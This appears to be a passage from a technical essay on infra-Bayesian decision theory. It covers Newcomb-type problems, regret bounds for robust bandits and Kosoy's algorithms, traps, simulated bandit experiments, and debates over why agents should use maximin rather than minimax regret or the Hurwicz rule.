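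The designer can also treat the chance of seeing a full box as infinitely small instead of zero, and let even that chance lead to Nirvana. Or the designer can skip the Nirvana trick and specify what happens under each policy. The perfect version of the transparent problem therefore causes trouble for the trick, but not for infra-Bayesian hypotheses in general.

Some other cases are harder to accommodate:

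- The version with infinite Nirvana requires the agent's policy to be deterministic. A single action can disprove the prediction "the agent will one-box", but not the prediction "the agent will one-box with probability 0.6". An agent that needs to randomise has to use a coin or some other device in its environment.
- The predictor can't give much weight to the very distant future. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, it may fill the box if it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not if it requires the agent to one-box forever. Otherwise, a change to the policy in some remote round could completely change what happens today, and the proof that a best policy exists would fail.
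- The theory assumes that the agent remembers its history, so Appel and Kosoy's original treatment doesn't cover the absent-minded driver, who can't tell which of two identical junctions he has reached.

All these results also assume that the agent starts with the right hypothesis about the predictor, which *Belief functions and decision theory* admits is a kind of cheating.

### A simulated test

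*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. One-boxing therefore pays 10 or 0, and two-boxing pays 11 or 1. The agent picks a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor, whose accuracy α ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

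p · (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The opaque box is worth 10 times this probability on average, and two-boxing adds 1 with probability 1 − p. The average reward is therefore

p · (20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

This rises with p if α is above 0.55, so the best policy is then to always one-box. It falls with p if α is below 0.55, and the best policy is then to always two-box.

| Accuracy α | Always one-box | Always two-box |
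|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. The same approach found the best policies for several related problems, including some that require randomising.

But the researchers gave the agent both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. With the accuracy known, each policy led to a single probability distribution, so the agent had no worst case to look for. It didn't need the Nirvana trick either, since its world model included how the prediction depends on the policy. A Bayesian agent that ranked whole policies with the same model would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can handle policy dependence, but provides little evidence about how it handles Knightian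 uncertainty.

A version in which the agent knew only that the accuracy α lies between 0.5 and 1 would test both. Always one-boxing then guarantees an average of at least 5, and always two-boxing guarantees at least 1. One-boxing with probability p = 0.5 guarantees more, because the terms in α cancel and the average is 5.5 whatever the accuracy. A maximin agent would therefore toss a coin, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior over α would always one-box and expect 7.5.

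## What infra-Bayesian agents can learn, and what caution costs

An agent that already knows a predictor's accuracy has nothing to learn, but more often an agent has several hypotheses about its environment and must learn from experience which to act on. This is harder for an infra-Bayesian agent than for a Bayesian one, because even the true hypothesis doesn't specify how part of the environment behaves, and that part may behave differently later. Researchers have mostly studied the problem in bandits, where the agent faces the same choice in every round, such as which of several slot machines to play.

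### The robust bandit game

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the problem as a game of T rounds between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows which arms it can pull, which outcomes are possible and how much reward each outcome brings. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. Before the first round, the adversary secretly picks one hypothesis, h*, to be the true one. Each round then has four steps:

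1. The learner pulls an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. A random draw from that distribution produces an outcome, which the learner sees.
4. The learner receives the reward for that arm and outcome.

The adversary can pick a different distribution every time and can base its choice on the whole history. The learner may therefore discover which distributions the adversary is allowed to pick, but not which one it will pick next.

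Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew h*. This is the maximin value under the true hypothesis. The learning regret is

T · V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

Suppose arm S pays 0.45 for certain, as before, and the learner has two hypotheses about arm R. Under the first, R always has at least a 0.6 chance of paying 1, and under the second it always has at least a 0.3 chance. If the adversary picks the first hypothesis, V* is 0.6, and a learner that pulls S for 1,000 rounds has a learning regret of 600 − 450 = 150. If the adversary picks the second, V* is 0.45 and the same learner has no learning regret.

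A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, and the usual target is growth proportional to √T. For example, a regret of 10√T averages 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over a million.

### A lower benchmark than hindsight

Agnostic learning is the usual way to do without realizability. It assumes nothing about the environment and requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best policy in some fixed class. In a bandit, that policy is normally to always pull the single arm that would have earned the most over the whole run.

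The robust benchmark is lower than the reward of the best arm in hindsight. Suppose R pays with probability 0.9 in every round. The best arm then earns 900 over 1,000 rounds, but an agent that knew only that R pays with probability at least 0.6 could guarantee just 600. A learner that pulls S two-thirds of the time and R the rest also earns 600, so it has no learning regret, although it earns 300 less than the best arm.

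A lower benchmark can be worth accepting because the higher one is often out of reach. The higher one is within reach when there are only a few arms, since a standard algorithm called Exp3 does nearly as well as the best single arm however the adversary sets the rewards. But Exp3's regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so going from ten arms to a million multiplies it by more than 300. Problems with several steps can be worse. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kosoy adds that the best choice in hindsight may not even be well defined in a robust bandit, because the adversary chooses outcomes only for the arms that the learner pulls.

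The low benchmark matters less if the learner has many hypotheses. Several can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the best result that any true one guarantees. If the learner in the example also had the hypothesis "R always pays with probability at least 0.9", its benchmark would be 900.

Still, a regret bound permits some strange behaviour whenever the environment yields more reward than the best true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose a learner's benchmark is 0.4 per round, and it earns 0.7 per round for 1,000 rounds. It now has a surplus of 300, so it could earn nothing for the next 750 rounds without having any learning regret.

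How much foolish behavior the bound rules out depends on how closely some true hypothesis fits. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits that it can't influence and loses 10 every time a bit is 1. It can also take a pointless action that adds 1 to its loss. Bit n is 0 if n is divisible by a perfect square above 1, such as 4, 9 or 25, and otherwise it is 1, so about 60.8% of the bits are 1. No hypothesis describes the whole pattern, but one fixes every fourth and every ninth bit at 0 and leaves the rest open. In that hypothesis's worst case, two-thirds of the bits are 1, and an agent that never takes the pointless action loses 6.67 per bit. On the actual sequence, an agent that always took it would lose 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per bit, so a learner with low regret can't keep doing this. But if the action added only 0.5, the agent would lose 6.58 per bit, and the bound would allow it.

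### Optimism about hypotheses, pessimism within them

Kosoy's post *linear infra bayesian bandits* describes her 2024 thesis as the first attempt to prove non-trivial regret bounds in this setting, apart from one earlier result that was presented as being about two-player games. The published version, from 2025, includes an example about traffic lights. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. A planner sets the lights each day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but nobody can predict how they will divide them between the beach and the cinema, and the lights may affect their choices.

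Each hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road, and leaves the split to the adversary. The planner can learn the two averages but not the split, so it plans as if everyone will take whichever road has the longer waits. Neither of the older theories covers this case, because the traffic doesn't follow a fixed distribution and there are infinitely many ways to set the lights, with no guarantee that similar settings produce similar traffic.

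Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit the data so far. It optimistically selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward, then judges each arm pessimistically, by its worst case under that hypothesis, and pulls the best one. It keeps pulling that arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shorten the list substantially, then starts again with the new list.

In the example with S and R, the learner starts with the hypothesis that R pays with probability at least 0.6, because this would guarantee more than 0.45, and pulls R. If R then averages 0.6 or more, the learner earns at least what the hypothesis predicted, and it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis is true. If R averages clearly less, the learner drops the hypothesis and moves to S. Starting with the optimistic hypothesis therefore loses little reward here.

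Kosoy proves a regret bound for the algorithm that grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the hypotheses consist of linear equations about the average outcome. The bound depends on the number of unknown parameters but not on the number of arms. It also depends on the angle at which the equations cut through the boundary of the set of possible outcomes, a quantity with no counterpart in the classical theory.

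To see why the angle matters, suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1. Under the hypothesis, the average outcome lies somewhere on a horizontal line across the disc, and the reward is its horizontal coordinate. If the line passes through the centre, the worst-case reward is −1, and raising the line by 0.01 changes this to −0.99995. If the line is near the top, at a height of 0.99, the worst-case reward is about −0.14, and raising the line by a little under 0.01, to 0.9999, changes it to about −0.01. An error of about 0.01 in estimating the line's height therefore has thousands of times the effect near the top of the disc that it has at the centre. Kosoy's thesis shows that no bound of this type can avoid the problem altogether.

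### Which hypotheses a learner can master

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear equations to any set of hypotheses. They call a set learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret below a constant times T^p for some p below 1. Their test for learnability adapts a quantity that Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Let M̄ be the learner's current estimate of what each arm does, and let p now be the probabilities with which it pulls the arms. In one version, the learner chooses p to make the following as small as possible for whichever hypothesis M makes it largest:

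V_M − (expected reward under M̄) − γ · (expected squared distance from M̄ to M).

The first two terms give the reward the learner would forgo if M were true. The last term measures how quickly the learner would notice that M and its estimate disagree, and γ sets how much reward that information is worth. A hypothesis is troublesome only if it implies a much higher reward than the learner is getting and looks just like the learner's estimate on the arms the learner pulls. The distance is asymmetric, and it is zero whenever the estimate lies inside M's credal set, since everything the learner expects to see is then consistent with M.

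To form the estimate, Appel and Kosoy's learner uses an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis has its own bettor, like the gamblers in Kosoy's earlier work on forecasting. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so the odds must stop contradicting any true hypothesis. For a finite set of N hypotheses, the total error over all rounds is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ. With δ at 1%, this bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million.

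A market's prediction can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average. The market predicts 0.9, but the arm pays 0.8. The prediction doesn't contradict the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis has no reason to bet against it, and the learner keeps getting less than the market predicted. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who lowers the prediction by profiting whenever the market overestimates the reward. A Bayesian learner doesn't need one, because an ordinary hypothesis gives an exact average, which any overestimate contradicts.

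The theory also covers reinforcement learning in short episodes, if we treat each policy for an episode as an arm. For a robust MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret bound over T episodes grows like H · √(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new one is eventually lower. If we put both bounds on the same reward scale and leave out constants and logarithms, this happens only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for ten states and four actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also too slow to run on all but small problems.

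Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, removes both rewards and probabilities and asks only whether a learner can find out what is possible. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be in a second's time but don't determine what the driver will do. In each round the learner sees a situation x and names a set α of outcomes. If y is what actually happens and h*(x) is the set of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, the prediction is correct when

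y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

A learner makes an overconfidence mistake when its prediction leaves out the actual outcome, and an underconfidence mistake when it includes an outcome that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy proves that the number of mistakes the best learner can't avoid over N rounds follows one of only three patterns, depending on the set of hypotheses: it stays below a constant, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N. The √N case doesn't occur in the classical theory, where each hypothesis allows one outcome per situation.

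The middle case arises because nobody tells the learner about its underconfidence mistakes. For example, one switch on a panel might always turn on a light, while the others may or may not. In each of N rounds, someone flips a switch and the learner predicts either "light" or "light or no light". The second answer is always a mistake for the reliable switch, but the learner never finds out, because the answer allows for the light coming on. One reasonable strategy is to give the cautious answer until a switch has worked m times without failing, then predict "light" until it fails. This leads to at most m mistakes on the reliable switch. Each of the other switches has to work m times before it can cause a mistake, so together they cause at most N/m. With m = √N, the total is at most 2√N, or 200 in 10,000 rounds. A learner that doesn't randomise can't do much better, since Kosoy's results imply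 that a panel of 100 switches can force it to make 99 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

### Learning in a reasonable time

These bounds are stated in rounds and don't measure how long the learner has to compute between them. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy guessed that no fast algorithm had been found for the linear case because nobody had worked on it yet. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak published one, though for a narrower class of problems. Its running time is polynomial in T and in the size of the problem, and its regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require it.

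In their version, the arms x and the outcomes y are points in two balls, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of equations

Cy + Bx + d = 0

that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner doesn't know B, C or d. The vectors (1, x, y) that satisfy the equations all lie in one flat subspace, so the learner's task is to find out enough about that subspace. It represents what it knows by an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball and grows in the directions in which it has seen outcomes. The simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's two algorithms works in blocks of n rounds:

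1. For each arm, find the outcomes whose vectors lie inside the ellipsoid. These are the outcomes that the learner currently thinks the adversary can produce.
2. If some arm has no such outcomes, choose that arm, since the learner knows too little about it.
3. Otherwise, find the worst of these outcomes for each arm and choose the arm whose worst outcome is best.
4. Pull the chosen arm n times and average the outcomes.
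5. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. If not, leave the ellipsoid alone.

Step 3 applies maximin to a list of outcomes that is probably incomplete. The learner lets the adversary choose only outcomes that the learner has seen evidence for, so it never underestimates what an arm can guarantee, apart from sampling error. As before, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what happens under it.

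If a block's average falls inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least the value it expected, which was at least V*, minus a sampling error of about 1/√n per round. If the average falls outside, the learner may have lost up to n times the range of the reward, but the ellipsoid then grows by a large enough factor that this can happen only about log n times. The total regret is roughly n · log n + T/√n. The best block length n is about T^(2/3), so the regret also grows like T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the blocks are about 10,000 rounds long and the regret is about 10,000, multiplied by a constant and some logarithms.

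The fixed blocks are wasteful because a learner that sees something very surprising still has to finish the block. The second algorithm replaces the edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty. It considers every outcome, but adds λ times a measure of how far the outcome lies from what it has seen, so unfamiliar outcomes count less in the minimum. It ends a block as soon as the accumulated surprise passes a threshold, so blocks vary in length. The regret is then about λ · log T + T/λ, and setting λ = √T reduces it to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak had found most of the slower algorithm, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved its regret to √T when they gave it their notes.

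Choosing the arm is the hard part of the computation because it requires maximising a minimum over infinitely many arms. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation problem. For the simpler algorithm, this problem has nine quadratic constraints, regardless of how many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known method solves problems of this form in polynomial time.

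Small changes to the set-up make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. This is a serious restriction, because a finite list of possible events is the most natural way to describe an outcome. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the arms fill a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, instead of a ball, or if the equations contain products of the arm and the outcome. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known, so learning is hard too. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known but learning is still hard.

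NP-hardness makes it unlikely that a fast general-purpose learner of this kind exists, so designers will have to look for hypotheses with special structure. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, which a designer may never encounter.

### Traps

In a bandit, no mistake is final, because the arm that guarantees V* remains available in every round. Episodic reinforcement learning is similar, since each episode starts afresh.

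A trap is an action with permanent consequences, and the theory has no good account of how a learner should handle traps. Suppose a learner must choose between two doors. One gives a reward of 1 in every round forever, and the other gives 0 forever. The good door is on the left under the first hypothesis and on the right under the second. Over T rounds, a learner that goes left with probability q has an expected regret of about (1 − q) · T under the first hypothesis and q · T under the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no learner can have low regret under both hypotheses.

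Now suppose the agent can also stay outside, where the reward is 0.9 per round. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, each door is worth 0.5 per round, so an agent following the infra-Bayesian decision rule stays outside. That seems right, but the agent then has a learning regret of 0.1 · T under either hypothesis. An optimistic learner does worse because it goes through the left door, where one hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. Optimism did little harm in a bandit because the learner lost only a few rounds when a hypothesis was wrong.

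Ordinary learning theory has the same gap, and infra-Bayesianism wasn't designed to fill it. The existing theorems avoid it by considering only hypotheses without traps, such as those in which the agent can always return to any earlier situation whatever the adversary does, but real environments do have traps. Cohen and Hutter's agent, which is pessimistic about hypotheses and leaves exploration to a mentor, is a more natural design when some mistakes are permanent, but the mentor must already know where the traps are.

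### Two experiments with bandits

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) reports two experiments that measure the benefits and drawbacks of caution. The first is the test with two slot machines, whose chances of paying keep changing, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine. At worst, that machine's chance of paying is 0.4 while the first's is 0.7, so the agent loses 0.3 per step compared with playing the better machine. The paper compares this agent with Bayesian agents that are certain each machine's chance of paying is at a particular end of its range. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first machine is better always plays it, and can lose up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per step.

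The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian with a badly chosen prior, but not than one with a uniform prior. Neither agent learns anything in this test. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first had given higher rewards for thousands of steps. The researchers call this correct under Knightian uncertainty, since an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive.

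That defence is weaker than it sounds. With only two arms, Exp3 earns nearly as much as always choosing the arm that turns out better, even against an adversary. If the first arm gave a reward of 0.7 per step and the second 0.4 for 10,000 steps, the infra-Bayesian agent would earn about 4,000 and Exp3 not much less than 7,000. In the worst case, Exp3 would still earn nearly 0.4 per step. So an agent can take advantage of a favourable environment while giving up very little of its guarantee.

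The second experiment, called a trap bandit, has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a 1,000 loss. We can infer from the reported figures that this chance is 1% and that each run has 100 steps. The expected reward from one pull of the 0.7 arm in a risky world is then 9.6 lower than from the other arm. In a safe world, the expected reward from one pull of the 0.3 arm is 0.4 lower than from the 0.7 arm.

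The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world, which is a stricter standard than the learning regret of the robust bandit game.

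| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the dangerous arm once, learns that it probably gives the higher reward, and avoids it from then on. A Bayesian with the right prior does the same. A Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls the dangerous arm about 63 times in a typical run, roughly as many as we would expect if it continued until the first disaster. Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, hardly helps, and its median regret with the wrong prior is 595.2.

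A Bayesian agent does this badly only if its prior is very wrong. Once it knows which arm gives the higher reward, that arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10α, where α is the probability of a risky world, and the other arm has an expected value of 0.3. The agent therefore avoids the higher-reward arm whenever α is above 4%. A designer who had no idea which kind of world to expect and set α to 50% would get an agent as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a designer to choose α, but not that choosing α is difficult when the possible losses are known to be this lopsided.

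In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, so its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The rare risky worlds don't make up for this. The Bayesian loses about 610 in one world out of a hundred and very little in the others, an average of roughly 7 per run, compared with nearly 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The extra regret comes from combining "safe" and "risky" by union. If the two hypotheses had been weighted instead, the agent would have behaved just like a Bayesian, since neither hypothesis leaves anything else unspecified.

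The robust benchmark doesn't reflect this lost reward if we treat "safe or risky" as a single hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, an agent can guarantee at most 0.3 per step, which is about what the infra-Bayesian agent gets in a safe world. If "safe" is a separate hypothesis, the benchmark in a safe world rises to 0.7, and the agent can reach it only by testing the higher-reward arm. That arm isn't strictly a trap, despite the experiment's name, because an agent that loses 1,000 can switch arms and carry on. An agent that tests the arm until the first disaster loses an expected 960 in a risky world. In a safe world it gains 0.4 per step, so it needs 2,400 steps to gain as much.

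With only 100 steps, then, the test isn't worth running unless risky worlds are rare. Over a million steps it would be worth running, but the agent in the experiment would still never run it, because it always takes the arm with the best worst case. It has no counterpart to the optimistic step in Kosoy's algorithms, and the researchers accept that its regret can grow in proportion to time.

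## Why maximin and not another rule

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it could in principle use another rule. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the theory for the Alignment Newsletter after Kosoy's AXRP interview and saw nothing that required the agent to assume the worst.

Shah suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match. It does in Newcomb's problem, because the Nirvana trick has a best-case version. Shah found risk aversion an inadequate defence of worst-case reasoning, because people's risk aversion is quite unlike literal worst-case reasoning, and the theory's results don't seem to depend on risk aversion. Perhaps the agent only has to avoid averaging over what it can't model, and many rules would do. Shah wanted to know which rules work and why.

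Kosoy told Filan (2021), the host of AXRP, that we can think of an infradistribution's concavity, which makes hedging worthwhile, as a way of making risk-averse decisions. Appel added that the converse also holds, since any risk-averse valuation of this kind is equivalent to being deeply uncertain about some part of the environment and expecting the worst from it.

Shah worried that the set then has to both reflect the facts and express how cautious the agent is. Suppose another agent produces the odd-numbered bits of a sequence and seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A risk-averse gambler would place a small bet on 1, but an agent with Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them.

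Appel answered this by using more than one hypothesis. Suppose each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6 under hypothesis A, while hypothesis B puts no constraint on the odd bits. A single bet of 1 unit at even odds has a worst-case expected gain of 0.2 under A and a loss of 1 under B, so the agent bets only if A has a weight above 5/6. With 1,000 bets available, the agent can plan to stop once it is 20 units behind. This plan gains about 200 in A's worst case and loses at most 20 under B, so a weight above 1/11 is enough. The agent then behaves much like a sensible gambler, but mainly because of its prior. The example doesn't justify using the minimum within each hypothesis.

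### Any guarantee a designer might want

Kosoy's main reply to Shah was that worst-case reasoning gives guarantees, such as the bounds on learning regret, and best-case reasoning doesn't. With the slot machines S and R, a best-case agent picks R because R might pay 0.9 on average. But 0.9 is only an upper limit, and the agent may get 0.4.

This is a good argument against best-case reasoning, but it doesn't single out maximin. Minimax regret also picks R, and it guarantees that the agent's expected reward will be at most 0.05 below the better arm's.

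Maximin's guarantee is most valuable against a real opponent. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents trivially play zero-sum games optimally, because they already imagine a zero-sum opponent. For other games, Kosoy conjectured in 2021, and expected to prove, that the agents settle on "rationalizable" strategies, those left after repeatedly discarding any strategy that is never a best response. They would then earn at least the maximin payoff among the remaining strategies.

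Kosoy also made a more general claim, that virtually any guarantee a designer might want has an infra-Bayesian form. Suppose the designer writes a series of requirements, each stricter than the last. Requirement n sets a minimum expected utility gₙ(μ) for every environment μ, and a policy π meets it if

E_μ[U(π)] ≥ gₙ(μ) for every μ.

The designer wants the policy that meets the strictest possible requirement. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions about the functions gₙ, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which maximising the lower expectation yields that policy. Kosoy described the theorem as unpublished and didn't list the assumptions, so the general claim is hard to assess.

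A simple case is easy to check, however. Let the strictness s vary continuously, and let the minimum in each environment rise with s in a straight line:

g_s(μ) = (s − b_μ) / λ_μ, where λ_μ is positive and b_μ isn't negative.

A policy meets requirement s in environment μ exactly when λ_μ · E_μ[U(π)] + b_μ is at least s. The strictest requirement it meets everywhere is therefore

the minimum of λ_μ · E_μ[U(π)] + b_μ over all μ,

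which is a lower expectation over a set of affine measures. The scale factors and offsets, which Appel and Kosoy introduced for updating, here express how much the designer demands in each environment.

The theorem would show that the infra-Bayesian format is flexible, but a flexible format can also express foolish demands. For example, a designer who makes demands in only one environment gets an ordinary expected-utility maximiser for that environment. People who prefer minimax regret to maximin disagree with maximin's supporters about which guarantee is worth having, and the theorem doesn't help to settle that.

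### Minimax regret as maximin with offsets

Kosoy's next reply was that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function. The proof is short when there are finitely many distributions and policies. Let M(P) be the highest expected utility that any available policy gets under P, and let K be the largest value of M(P). Minimising the largest value of M(P) − E_P[U(π)] is the same as

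choosing π to maximise the minimum of E_P[U(π)] + K − M(P) over all P.

So each distribution becomes an affine measure with a scale factor of 1 and an offset of K − M(P), which is never negative. For the two slot machines, the best arm is worth 0.45 at p = 0.4 and 0.9 at p = 0.9, so the offsets are 0.45 and 0.

| Arm | Value at p = 0.4 | Value at p = 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | 0.45 + 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
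| R | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 | 0.90 + 0 = 0.90 | 0.85 |

Maximin with these offsets picks R, as minimax regret does, whereas maximin without them picks S.

But the offsets depend on which arms are available as well as on the utility function. Adding arm T, which is worth 0.9 at p = 0.4, lowers the offset there from 0.45 to 0. S is now worth 0.45 in the worst case and R only 0.40, so the agent switches to S. The new arm alone causes this switch, even though it looks like a change in the agent's beliefs about R.

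A designer can avoid the switch by using separate menus for measuring regret and for choosing, as *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows. If the agent always measures regret against the better of S and R, the offsets stay at 0.45 and 0. T is then worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent keeps choosing R. But the designer has to justify the menu used to measure regret, and a menu that omits good options understates how much the agent gives up.

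### The Hurwicz rule as maximin on a smaller set

Kosoy has a similar reduction for the Hurwicz rule. Let π* be the policy that the rule selects when the worst case has weight t, and let Q be the distribution in the credal set C that is best for π*. Now move every distribution in C part of the way towards Q. The new set C′ contains

tP + (1 − t)Q, for every P in C.

Let L′(π) be the lower expectation of π over C′. Then for every policy π,

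L′(π) = t · L(π) + (1 − t) · E_Q[U(π)]

≤ t · L(π) + (1 − t) · H(π)

≤ t · L(π*) + (1 − t) · H(π*) = L′(π*).

The first inequality holds because no distribution in C gives π more than H(π), and the second holds because the Hurwicz rule selected π*. The final equality holds because Q is the best case for π*. So maximin on the smaller set also selects π*. If another policy ties with π* on that set, both inequalities are equalities for that policy, so it also ties with π* under the Hurwicz rule.

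With t = 0.5, the Hurwicz rule picks R over S, and the best case for R is p = 0.9. Moving every p halfway towards 0.9 changes the range from 0.4–0.9 to 0.65–0.9. R is then worth at least 0.65, more than S's 0.45.

Maximin over the smaller set reproduces the Hurwicz rule's choice but not its whole ranking. With t = 0.4, the Hurwicz scores of R, T and S are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.45. The smaller set has p between 0.7 and 0.9, and T is worth 0 at p = 0.9. If R breaks down, the Hurwicz rule picks T, but an agent that kept the old set would pick S. To match the Hurwicz rule, the agent has to build a new set around T's best case, so it must solve the Hurwicz problem before it can express the solution as maximin.

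Kosoy defends the reduction using simplicity priors, which give more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. If the utility function is simple and t isn't too small, the smaller set is nearly as easy to describe as the original, so the agent's prior already gives it substantial weight. On this view, we lose little by treating Hurwicz agents as maximin agents with slightly different priors. But if the utility function is complicated, the resulting prior is rather biased. As t approaches 0, the smaller set shrinks to the single distribution Q and the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian.

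A commenter concluded instead that the argument shows that simplicity priors resemble or support Hurwicz-like rules, not that maximin is fundamental. Kosoy replied that the argument shows that anyone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule can restate it as maximin with little loss, but doesn't justify the rule itself.

Kosoy expects the same argument to cover a much broader class of rules, in which the agent has a family of credal sets and values each policy by its lower expectation over the set most favourable to that policy. The Hurwicz rule belongs to this class. Its family has one set for each member of C, made by shrinking C towards that member. To imitate a rule in this class, the agent applies maximin to only the set most favourable to the policy that the rule selects.

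### What the reductions prove

I think these reductions show that beliefs can imitate many decision rules if those beliefs can depend on the agent's goals and options. If a rule were fundamental because it could imitate others, expected utility would be at least as fundamental as maximin. When the minimax theorem applies, a maximin policy also maximises expected utility under the least favourable prior. The Hurwicz choice is a maximin choice on a smaller set, so a Bayesian can usually imitate it too.

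Kosoy's reductions are tighter than this one because any policy that is best after the rewriting was also best under the original rule. A Bayesian with the least favourable prior, by contrast, may be indifferent between the maximin policy and much worse ones. So an infra-Bayesian can reasonably keep maximin as the standard rule and adjust the agent's caution through its hypotheses. But people who disagreed about t will then disagree about how far to shrink the set, and the evidence doesn't settle that either.

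The reductions also make beliefs harder to reuse. An agent with any goal and any menu of arms can use a credal set fitted to data about the slot machines. The offsets for minimax regret and the smaller set for the Hurwicz rule are correct only for the problem they were derived from. A designer who wants a world model that other people can check has a good reason to keep the original credal set and state the decision rule separately.

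### Which rules allow learning

Kosoy has also proposed judging a rule by whether an agent that follows it can learn, a test that doesn't depend on rewriting one rule as another. The test covers rules that score a policy by what could happen over a short stretch of the agent's life. For each environment the agent might face, nature's possible choices produce a credal set over such stretches, and the rule gives this set a score. Maximin, for example, uses the lowest expected reward. A set of hypotheses is learnable under a rule if some family of policies scores almost as well as possible under every hypothesis in the set, once the agent gives enough weight to the distant future.

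Under maximin, an agent can learn a large class of finite environments in which it can always return to any earlier situation. The same is true under the Hurwicz rule and, apparently, under any rule whose score never falls when nature gets more options, such as best-case reasoning. Learnability alone doesn't rule out rules of this last type, but Kosoy finds them uninteresting because the agent can in effect assume that nature is trying to help.

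Other reasonable-looking rules fail. One takes the worst case of each of two kinds of reward separately and adds the results. The problem appears in a small example where, in each round, the agent chooses x or y and nature then produces A or B.

| Action | Rewards if nature produces A | Rewards if nature produces B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0 |
| y | 0 and 0.9 | 0 and 1 |

The agent has three hypotheses: nature always produces A, nature always produces B, or nature can do either. To score well under the first two, it must eventually play x if it keeps seeing A and y if it keeps seeing B. For such an agent, the worst case for the first reward under the third hypothesis is a long run of B, and the worst case for the second is a long run of A. Both worst-case rewards are close to 0, so the total is too. An agent that always played x would score 0.9 under the third hypothesis, so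 no learner can come close to the best score under all three.

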